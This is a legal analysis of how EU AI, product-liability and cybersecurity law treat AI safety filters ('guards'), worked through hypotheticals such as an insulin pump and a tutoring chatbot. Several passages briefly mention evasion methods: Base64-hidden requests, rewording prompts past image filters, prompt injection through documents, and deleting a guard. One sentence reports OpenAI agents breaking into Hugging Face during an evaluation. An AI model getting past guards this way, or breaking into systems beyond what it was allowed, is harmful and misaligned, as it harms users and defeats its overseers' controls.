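Under Article 3, a safety component is a part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or would endanger people's health and safety, or property, if it failed. The European Union narrowed the first half in July 2026, so a part now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

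The amendment also excludes systems used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A filter for defamation or leaked personal data would therefore not normally be a safety component.

Even a safety component is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be part of a product, such as a toy or a medical device, that is covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The product must also require assessment by an independent body for health or safety reasons. A talking toy that requires assessment only because of its radio transmitter doesn't meet the second condition.

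A filter that stops an ordinary chatbot from encouraging self-harm probably meets the definition, since its purpose is to reduce a risk to health. But a chatbot on a website isn't an Annex I product, so meeting the definition doesn't make the filter high-risk by that route. The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that doesn't include general conversation or content moderation. The list includes parts of critical infrastructure, but according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines cover only systems that provide direct physical protection for the infrastructure. On that reading, a jailbreak filter on a power company's help desk would not count.

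The result is different in a medical product. Suppose a manufacturer sells an insulin pump with an assistant that answers questions about doses and a guard that blocks dangerous answers. The guard's purpose is to prevent injury, so if the pump needs an independent assessment, the guard will be high-risk from 2 August 2028. A politeness filter in the same pump would normally fall outside the definition, but it would meet the definition if it could mistakenly block an urgent warning, because that failure would endanger the patient.

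The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 support this reading. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that they treat supervision of another system as a safety function, which fairly describes what a guard does. But the draft predates the July amendment, and the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

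Industrial machines are a third case. A factory robot that takes spoken commands might have a guard that rejects any command to move while someone is within reach. The guard is clearly a safety component, but the July amendment took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must carry over provisions including those on data quality, accuracy and incident reports, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 25, which governs relations with suppliers. The robot's maker may therefore have no legal claim to information from the guard's supplier, while the pump's maker may have one.

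### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

A company can take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system that someone else made. Article 25 lists three ways:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

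The third is the easiest to do by accident with a guard. An employer might take a toxicity guard that its developer intended for chatbot messages, run it over job applicants' letters, and reject the people it flags. Screening applicants is a high-risk use, so the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system. Its duties would include managing the system's risks and ensuring that the training data meets quality standards, even though the employer had no part in labelling that data.

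A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Retuning the guard in the insulin pump could easily qualify. Even a little training can have a large effect, as it did on Granite Guardian in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A manufacturer could reduce the uncertainty by assessing certain kinds of retuning in advance. A bank that retunes the guard on an ordinary customer chatbot doesn't become a provider under Article 25, because neither the chatbot nor the guard is high-risk.

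It will often be hard to tell where the line falls. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises advanced AI, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on the value chain in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

Article 25 also makes the manufacturer of a product such as a medical device the provider of a safety component that reaches the market under the manufacturer's name. The pump's maker would therefore answer to regulators for the guard even if it had installed an unmodified copy.

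### What the original supplier still owes

When a second company becomes the provider, the first stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the second. The European Union made this duty more specific in July 2026, and it now includes giving the second company sufficient technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A company that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the middle tier of fines under the Act.

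This is close to what a buyer of a guard needs, and more than most model cards provide. But the original provider can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The draft guidelines give it another reason to do so. According to Mayer Brown, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, will be deemed to intend those uses. A guard's developer can therefore avoid both the duty and the presumption with one sentence in a model card. That sentence is of some use to buyers, because it warns them that nobody has assessed the guard for high-risk uses.

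Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A company that sells a guard for the insulin pump would have to sign one, and a paid labelling firm might too, if its work counts as a service used in the system.

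Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so the supplier of an open-source guard needs to know whether it is one. The Commission's indicative test is whether a model took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and can generate text, images or audio. Even above that figure, a model with a narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

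A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" seems just as narrow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a harder case, because it reasons in text about any policy a customer writes. If a guard is narrow and free, its developer needs no agreement with the pump's maker. But Google might need one for the Gemma model inside the guard, even though it has never dealt with the pump's maker. Article 25 doesn't settle how far up the chain the duty reaches.

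The Act also requires information to pass back up the supply chain. Companies that use a high-risk system must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it endangers people, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. This would give developers the fault reports that few of them request in their model cards, but only for high-risk systems and only from 2027 or 2028.

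The transition rules could discourage repairs. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose the pump goes on sale in 2027 and its guard misses dangerous advice in Polish. If retraining the guard counted as a significant design change, the whole pump would come under the Act, so the manufacturer might prefer not to fix the defect. The guidelines could prevent this by stating that correcting a safety defect is not a significant design change.

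### What makers of general-purpose models must disclose

Article 53 applies to the base models from which developers make guards, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. It gives their providers four tasks:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, who can request it;
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
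- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Companies that build on a model receive less information about it than the authorities do. Annex XII lists what these companies must receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size and licence, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. Annex XI, the authorities' list, adds the main design choices, the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Neither list requires error rates for ordinary models, but Article 53 requires the documentation to stay up to date and give builders a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations".

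If Google found that Gemma 3 misread threats in Thai, this general duty would arguably require it to tell NVIDIA. But nothing in Article 53 would require NVIDIA to pass the warning on to the companies that use its guard.

Google might not have to give the warning, because free and open-source models are exempt from the first two tasks. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Charging for the model disqualifies it. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, dual licensing, in which commercial users pay, also disqualifies a model, as does collecting users' personal data for anything but security. Alibaba's Qwen 3, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, is a strong candidate. Gemma is less certain to qualify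 because Google's terms prohibit certain uses.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk can't use the exemption, and they must also test the models against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A provider that relies on a guard to control one of those risks would have to check whether the guard works. This duty is probably the Act's strongest means of regulating the guards of the largest chatbots, although it applies to the model and covers only large-scale risks.

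Open-source developers still have to publish the training summary. From it, a guard's developer can learn, for example, that a base model was trained on little text in some language. But the summary covers the base model's training content, and a guard's mistakes often come from examples and labels that someone added later. If the guard isn't itself a general-purpose model, Article 53 doesn't require a summary of those additions.

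The duties between a base model's supplier and a builder can therefore depend on what the builder makes. Alibaba may owe an ordinary chatbot company no documentation for a free Qwen model, but it would need a written agreement with a medical manufacturer that used the same model in a high-risk device.

### Whether a small adapter makes a new provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version and take on the duties in Article 53. According to the news site PYMNTS, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, as an indicator. The modifier becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

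If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to *EU AI Act unpacked*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

NVIDIA's first guard trained on Aegis 2.0 came nowhere near this. Its training took about an hour on eight A100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. The most it could have used is

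8 chips × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The lowest fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 3,700 times what NVIDIA could have used. The real threshold was higher, at a third of the compute Meta used to train the original model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and a common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens and then by six, which gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the eight-billion-parameter version. A third of that is about 27,000 times what NVIDIA could have used.

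Guards fall short of the compute threshold mainly because their datasets are tiny compared with those of base models. The adapter's small size matters less, because LoRA still passes every example through the whole model and so saves only about a third of the computation per token. Suppose an outside company fully fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 2.8 million examples, as many as Alibaba used for YuFeng-XGuard. With 1,000 tokens per example and three passes over the data, it would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about one-eightieth of the threshold.

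The threshold is also irrelevant to most guards in the inventory by Wu and colleagues, because the guards' developers made the base models themselves. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, the threshold applies only to downstream companies, and the original provider's own fine-tuning counts as part of the same model.

Compute is a reasonable test of whether a company has created something comparable to a new general-purpose model, and it spares thousands of small fine-tuners from repeating the same documentation. But it is a poor test of whether a modification matters for safety, as Granite Guardian's collapse suggests. A modifier that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own modification, which for a guard means the tuning data and how the developer trained on it. This information would be the most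 useful, but the threshold exempts modifiers below it from providing it.

### The ban on systems that generate intimate or abusive images

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned certain systems that generate or manipulate two kinds of material. One is realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material, whether or not it shows a real child. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to legal scholar Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

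A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system made for this purpose, such as a "nudify" app. It also breaks the ban if it markets a general image generator for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and which lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and correct observed or reported misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

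The preamble to the EU regulation lists examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, training the model to refuse, prompt guardrails, content classifiers and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The legality of selling a generator can therefore depend on its filter. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritize filtering training data and using input and output classifiers.

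The Act gives no acceptable miss rate, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A rate that looks good on a model card may be inadequate. Suppose a guard misses 5% of prohibited images, and a user keeps rewording a request that the generator would otherwise fulfil. If each attempt is independent, the user has a better than even chance of getting a prohibited image within 14 attempts. That output is probably "reproducible" in the ordinary sense. The provider could reduce the risk by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests, which a guard can't do by itself.

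Open-source generators get no exemption from the ban. If a provider publishes a generator with a separate guard, a user may be able to delete the guard with one line of code. The preamble requires providers to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't involve significant technical modification, and deleting one line hardly seems significant. Such a provider should therefore rely more on cleaned data and on changes to the generator itself. The preamble does make the form of release relevant to judging corrective measures, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

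### When the safeguard comes from another company

The ban applies to the provider of the generator, no matter who built the safeguard. If a small company sells an image app with a guard bought from a supplier and the guard fails, the company can't defend itself by blaming the supplier. It can only argue that its safeguards as a whole were reasonable and adequate. The supplier faces no fine under the ban, because its guard doesn't generate anything.

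The app's provider therefore needs its own evidence that the guard works with its generator. It can test the guard on adult nudity using images from people who have agreed to this use. Testing it on child abuse material is much harder, since possessing such images is normally a crime. The preamble accepts legitimate testing to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. Most small providers will have to depend on the guard's supplier or a specialist organisation for these test results.

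Yet the Act doesn't require the supplier to provide them. The written agreement in Article 25 applies to high-risk systems, and an ordinary image app isn't one. The app's provider therefore has less right to information about its guard than the maker of the insulin pump, even though it risks the Act's highest fines.

A paying customer can use its contract to fill this gap by asking for test results, notice of every new version and prompt help when users report a failure. It should also have a second safeguard ready, because the provider would still have to comply the next day if a supplier changed or closed a hosted guard, as Jigsaw is closing Perspective. A company that relied on an unmaintained free guard such as NudeNet would find it hard to show that it had matched the state of the art.

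Regulators, too, may see only part of the chain. The AI Office has sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, so it can examine Google's model and Google's chatbot together. If a different company builds a chatbot on Google's model, a national authority usually supervises the chatbot while the Commission supervises the model. To find out whether a fault came from the model or the guard, an investigator would then need both authorities to cooperate.

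### What no duty covers, and the case for open source

Suppose an ordinary customer-service chatbot uses the guard from the earlier example, which passes veiled threats because of an invented labelling error in Aegis 2.0. The Act requires the chatbot's provider to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to have a guard, test it or report its misses. NVIDIA doesn't become a provider of a general-purpose model by adding a small adapter, and the narrow guard is not itself such a model. The annotators and the suppliers of prompts have no duties under the Act either. Even if NVIDIA discovered the error, the Act would not oblige it to correct the labels or warn anyone. An injured user might still have a claim for compensation under other laws.

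Part of this gap is deliberate, because the EU chose to regulate by risk. A shop's chatbot whose filter sometimes lets a rude message through doesn't need the same controls as an insulin pump. Lighter controls are harder to defend for a companion chatbot that teenagers consult about self-harm, where a missed message can do as much damage as a faulty medical device.

The open-source exemptions account for another part of the gap, and there are good reasons for them. Anyone can test an open guard, as Wu and colleagues did. A university group can't negotiate with every company that downloads its work, and would probably stop publishing if it had to. A buyer might also learn less from an agreement with the supplier of a closed guard than from a day of testing an open one.

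But readers can't tell from the weights who labelled the data, which ambiguous cases the developer treated as safe, or which weaknesses it knows about. The exemptions also depend on the licence rather than the developer's resources, so Alibaba and an engineer working in his free time can both use them, but a small firm that charges a modest fee for its guard can't.

It would be better to keep the exemption from written agreements and narrow the one for documentation. Large companies that release guards could publish a single public account of where the labels came from and the limitations and failure modes they know of. The Act already uses nearly the same wording for what an original provider must tell its successor, and its rules are already more lenient for smaller companies. Because a company could avoid disclosing failures by not testing for them, large companies should also have to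 publish miss rates for each language they advertise.

Some companies might respond by releasing fewer guards, especially if describing their data exposed them to copyright claims. The risk of fewer releases seems small for labels and error rates. NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI already publish much of this information voluntarily, and running a guard on a few thousand labelled messages costs very little compared with making it.

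## EU product liability and cybersecurity law: who pays and who must report flaws

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not give injured people a right to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, gives that right to people harmed by a defective product. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires companies to deal with security flaws in software and hardware, and to report some of them.

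The Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. A 1985 directive still governs older products. But a substantial modification makes a product legally new, so a chatbot launched in 2025 could come under the new rules in 2027 if its maker replaced the main model.

### What counts as a product, damage and a defect

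Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Its preamble mentions AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. A downloaded guard and a hosted one that works like Perspective API are therefore both probably products.

The Directive does not treat information as a product, and its preamble gives e-books, media files and bare source code as examples of information. A set of labelled prompts such as Aegis 2.0 is probably information too, so people who compile or label such data face little risk of liability under the Directive, even if their labels cause a guard's mistakes. A chatbot company could likewise argue that a harmful answer is only information. An injured user could reply that the defect lies in the software that wrote the answer and failed to block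 it. The rules are too new for a court to have decided this.

Liability is strict. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Only three kinds of damage count:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

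Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so a bank that loses business because its guard failed must rely on its contracts. If a biased guard keeps blocking someone's harmless messages, that person has no claim either, because the Directive doesn't cover discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial losses by themselves. Most false alarms therefore create no liability for the manufacturer under the Directive, but it may have to pay compensation if the guard misses something and a person is injured as a result. This gives manufacturers a reason to make guards block messages when in doubt.

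A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users and, for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a guard for self-harm messages has a similar purpose.

One missed message would rarely prove a defect, because every guard misses some. The existence of a better guard doesn't prove a defect either. A pattern of misses would be more likely to persuade a court, such as a guard that catches 90% of threats but only 40% of indirect messages about self-harm. Once one claimant has proved such a pattern, other claimants may find it easier to prove a defect, because every copy of a given version of a guard is the same and the preamble allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production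 series as one with a proven defect.

### Who has to pay

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of any defective component that caused the defect. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and some online platforms, possibly including app stores, become liable if they can't identify a responsible company or their own supplier within a month of a request.

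The injured person can collect the full sum from any one of the liable companies. That company can then seek a contribution from the others (recourse), and national law determines the shares. No contract or terms of service can limit what a company owes the injured person. The company owes the same amount even if an outsider, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm, but the injured person's own negligence can reduce it.

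A small software firm can protect itself from recourse by having its customer waive the right in their contract. The firm must have had fewer than 50 staff, and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, when it put the component on the market. The waiver is useful because a small firm could hardly sell a guard to a large company if one injury might bankrupt the small firm. But the waiver doesn't bind the injured person, who can still sue the small firm directly.

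A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving one of several defences. Three are especially relevant to guards:

- The defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This fails if the cause was software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time.
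- The manufacturer made only a component, and the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what anyone could have known, so a company cannot qualify for it by leaving its guard untested. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, so a guard's developer should keep old versions and test results for at least that long.

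### When free software is exempt

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that gives software away but uses people's data for advertising is still acting commercially. Non-profits usually aren't acting commercially, and putting software in an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market unless the developer does so as part of a business.

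It is less clear whether the exemption covers guards that companies such as NVIDIA give away. An injured person could argue that NVIDIA publishes guards to help sell its chips. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble gives this argument some support, since it treats an intention to make money from related services as a sign of commercial activity. NVIDIA could reply that the same preamble treats an open-source component as marketed only if its maker earns money from that component. The licence also matters, because a guard released under Google's restrictive terms for Gemma may not legally count as free software.

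### How an injured person can prove a defect

Users rarely know why a guard failed, so the Directive gives them access to evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For a guard, that could include message logs, thresholds, test results and labelling guidelines. The defendant may have to compile these in an understandable form, and the court can protect trade secrets.

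The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Violating the AI Act's high-risk requirements could count as such a breach, but not before December 2027, and most chatbots won't be high-risk.

The presumption for complex cases will probably help claimants more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning is a source of such complexity, and claimants needn't explain how an AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

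Defendants must disclose only the evidence they have. A chatbot company that bought its guard can't produce the labelling guidelines, and the Directive leaves disclosure of evidence held by third parties to national law. A company that never tested its guard has no results to disclose, but it would also have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

### A tutoring chatbot and an injured student

Suppose an EU company sells a tutoring chatbot to families in a country that has adopted the new rules. It buys the chatbot's safety filter from a small EU firm, which made it by fine-tuning a filter that a university group had published free under an open-source licence. The group had built its filter on a large company's base model.

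A 15-year-old student sends the chatbot several messages about self-harm. The guard marks them as safe, so the product neither alerts her parents nor suggests help, and the chatbot carries on with the lesson. She later injures herself badly.

| Party | Can the family sue it under the Directive? | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring company | Yes, as manufacturer of the chatbot | The product was as safe as the public could expect, or she would have been injured anyway |
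| Small firm | Yes, as manufacturer of the guard | The tutoring company's design caused the failure, for instance because it set the threshold too high |
| University group | Probably not | It supplied free software outside a commercial activity |
| Large company | Possibly, if it supplied the base model commercially | The model wasn't defective, because nobody could expect an untuned model to detect self-harm reliably |

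The tutoring company can't defend itself by blaming its supplier, because it is liable for the components it uses. It would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness, since a test with a few hundred messages would probably have revealed it. Disputing causation would be a better defence. The family would have to persuade the court that an alert would probably have prevented the injury, or that such a defect typically causes injuries like hers. Causation would be easier to show if the chatbot had encouraged her.

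The small firm can't shift liability to the university either. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, even though the software's developer is not. The family wouldn't need to know where the weakness entered, though testing the base model, the university's guard and the firm's guard on the same messages could show this.

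Suppose the court holds both companies liable and awards €300,000. The family can collect all of it from the tutoring company. If national law put 60% of the responsibility on the small firm, the tutoring company could recover €180,000 from that firm and would bear the remaining €120,000. The tutoring company would bear the whole €300,000 if a valid waiver barred recovery or if the small firm had gone bankrupt without insurance. The family could instead collect everything from the small firm, which would then have to pursue the tutoring company for its share.

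Neither company could recover anything from the university group under the Directive, because they can seek recourse only against parties that are themselves liable. They could recover from the large company only if its base model was defective and the exemption for free software didn't apply. So if the university's tuning caused the weakness, the small firm and its customer would bear the cost. That seems fair, since both earned money from the guard and could have tested it. But the Directive doesn't require the university to correct the guard, which other companies may still be using.

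### If the facts were different

**The small firm may give its guard away.** If it does so under an open-source licence and outside any commercial activity, the family can sue only the tutoring company, which has no recourse against the firm. If the firm publishes the guard to attract paying customers for its support services, it is probably still acting commercially and therefore liable. A tutoring company that uses a free guard may therefore have to bear the whole cost of an injury.

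**If the tutoring company retuned the guard**, it would still be liable to the family as the chatbot's manufacturer. The small firm could argue that the defect didn't exist when it sold the guard, and could support this by testing the original version. The argument would be strong if the original caught 90% of self-harm messages and the retuned version caught 55%.

The defence might still fail if the firm had authorised the retuning. The Directive treats modifications that a manufacturer authorises or consents to as within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer can't use this defence for substantial modifications within its control. A firm that invites customers to fine-tune its guard could therefore be accepting some liability for their mistakes. The firm could still argue that the tutoring company's design caused the defect. To reduce the risk, it could authorise retuning on condition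 that the customer repeats a specified safety test afterwards.

If the tutoring company also sold the retuned guard to others, it could become the guard's manufacturer. A company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect. For example, a company that fitted new brakes to a car could use this defence if the airbag was faulty. The defence is much weaker for a neural network, because a LoRA adapter can influence every verdict.

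**The small firm disclosed the weakness on its model card.** The disclosure wouldn't defeat the family's claim, because the preamble says a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and a student can't be expected to read a component's model card. But it could change who bears the cost. If the card warned that the guard missed most indirect messages about self-harm and shouldn't be a product's only protection, the small firm could argue that the tutoring company's design was at fault. Even if that argument failed, a court might make the tutoring company pay a larger share.

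The Directive thus gives a component's maker a reason to publish specific weaknesses. Because liability is strict, the maker may have to pay whether or not it knew of a weakness, and a precise warning can help it. A vague warning such as "all the usual limitations" would help little. If the law punished only knowing misconduct, a frank model card could be damaging evidence.

### How far member states have adopted the rules

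A directive doesn't bind private companies by itself, so each member state must write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), most states were still far from finished with less than four months left.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden |
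| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain |

Some countries have probably adopted laws since then, as Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands aimed to do in the autumn. Austria has published a draft, but on 4 December it still had no government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In a country that misses the deadline, the student's family would probably have to sue under the old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive where they can, but the old law may still give the family less access to evidence and leave room to dispute whether software is a product.

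The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the Directive permits. Finland and Sweden have drafted easier conditions for the presumption in complex cases. Reed Smith notes that the Directive doesn't expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether those provisions are valid.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

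The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents. Their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act would cover the tutoring company's phone app, along with any remote processing the app needs that the company designed or commissioned. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's guidance, gives cloud computing as a typical example of such processing. But the Act doesn't cover cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, or websites that don't support a covered product. A supplier's hosted guard may therefore be subject to the Product Liability Directive but not to the Cyber Resilience Act.

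From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it uses someone else's component, even a free one. The preamble suggests checking that the component conforms to the Act, gets regular security updates and has no flaws listed in public databases, or running extra security tests. For a safety filter, testing is probably the most useful of these, because databases of software flaws rarely list the kinds of message a classifier misses.

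A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains it, fix the problem in its own product, and share the fix where appropriate. This would help developers of guards, who rarely learn how their guards fail in use. The duty to fix the product also applies when nobody maintains the component, so a company using NudeNet would have to fix its own product even if NudeNet's author didn't respond.

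The manufacturer must also draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level dependencies. It doesn't have to publish this list, but authorities can request it. The Act defines software as computer code, so a manufacturer could argue that a guard's weights and training data don't belong on the list. A list of top-level dependencies could also include the small firm's guard but omit the university's guard and the base model.

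Manufacturers already have to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

1. an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem;
2. a notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours;
3. a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available, or, for an incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification.

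The reports go through a single online platform to national response teams and ENISA. Stewards, which are organisations that systematically support open-source software for commercial use, must also report, to the extent that they take part in its development. A non-profit that maintains an open guard might qualify as a steward, but an individual developer such as NudeNet's author wouldn't, because a steward has to be a legal person such as a company or foundation.

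### Whether a misclassification is a "vulnerability"

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, defines a cyber threat as anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect computer systems, their users or other people. Read literally, these definitions could cover many guard failures.

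In the tutoring case, the guard misclassified a sincere message and nobody exploited anything. That is a dangerous failure, but it probably isn't a vulnerability. It also doesn't fit the Act's definition of a security incident, which concerns the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions.

Suppose someone hides a request in Base64, as Wu and colleagues did, and gets the chatbot to write threats against a classmate. A lawyer could argue that this meets the broad definition, because a person deliberately exploits a weakness and someone else suffers. An opponent could respond that the chatbot's computers, data and functions remain secure, and that the Act's purpose is cybersecurity, not control of what software writes.

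The clearest case is a guard meant to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking over the chatbot. If an attacker gets past it and obtains other students' records, they have used a flaw to breach confidentiality, and the company would have to report this once it had reliable evidence of the attack. A researcher who found the same flaw in a test wouldn't trigger the duty, because active exploitation requires a malicious actor. Brombach (2026) makes a similar point in *CRA Reporting* about flaws and incidents confined to development or internal systems.

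Whether a weakness in a guard must be reported may therefore depend on what an attacker does with it. The tutoring company would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours about stolen student records, but it would probably have no duty under this Act to report that its guard missed messages from students in danger. The Commission could at least state in its guidance whether deliberate evasion of a guard must be reported. A separate duty would suit accidental misses better, with a threshold based on the severity of the harm, because every guard makes such errors daily and reporting them all would make the serious ones hard to find.

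### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a further law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Liability would have been based on fault, so a claimant would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty of care. Under certain conditions, a court could then have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

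The proposal might have helped people with claims about guards that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. Under the directive, a school that carelessly switched off a chatbot's guard isn't a manufacturer, a university group that carelessly mislabelled self-harm messages may be exempt, and discrimination by a guard isn't a kind of damage that qualifies for compensation. Claims are still possible in all three cases under national fault-based law, but without the help with proof that the proposal offered.

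The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Her comparison supports the Product Liability Directive, which already treats software much like a charger, more than it supports the withdrawn proposal.

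Her case for covering testing and development is stronger. The Product Liability Directive covers only products that someone has marketed or put into service, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says such incidents have intensified the debate about harm before commercial deployment.

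On the other side, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. This is a fair reason to delay new safety rules, but the Act doesn't provide for compensation. A more convincing argument would be that legislators should first see how the new Product Liability Directive works, since many countries haven't adopted it.

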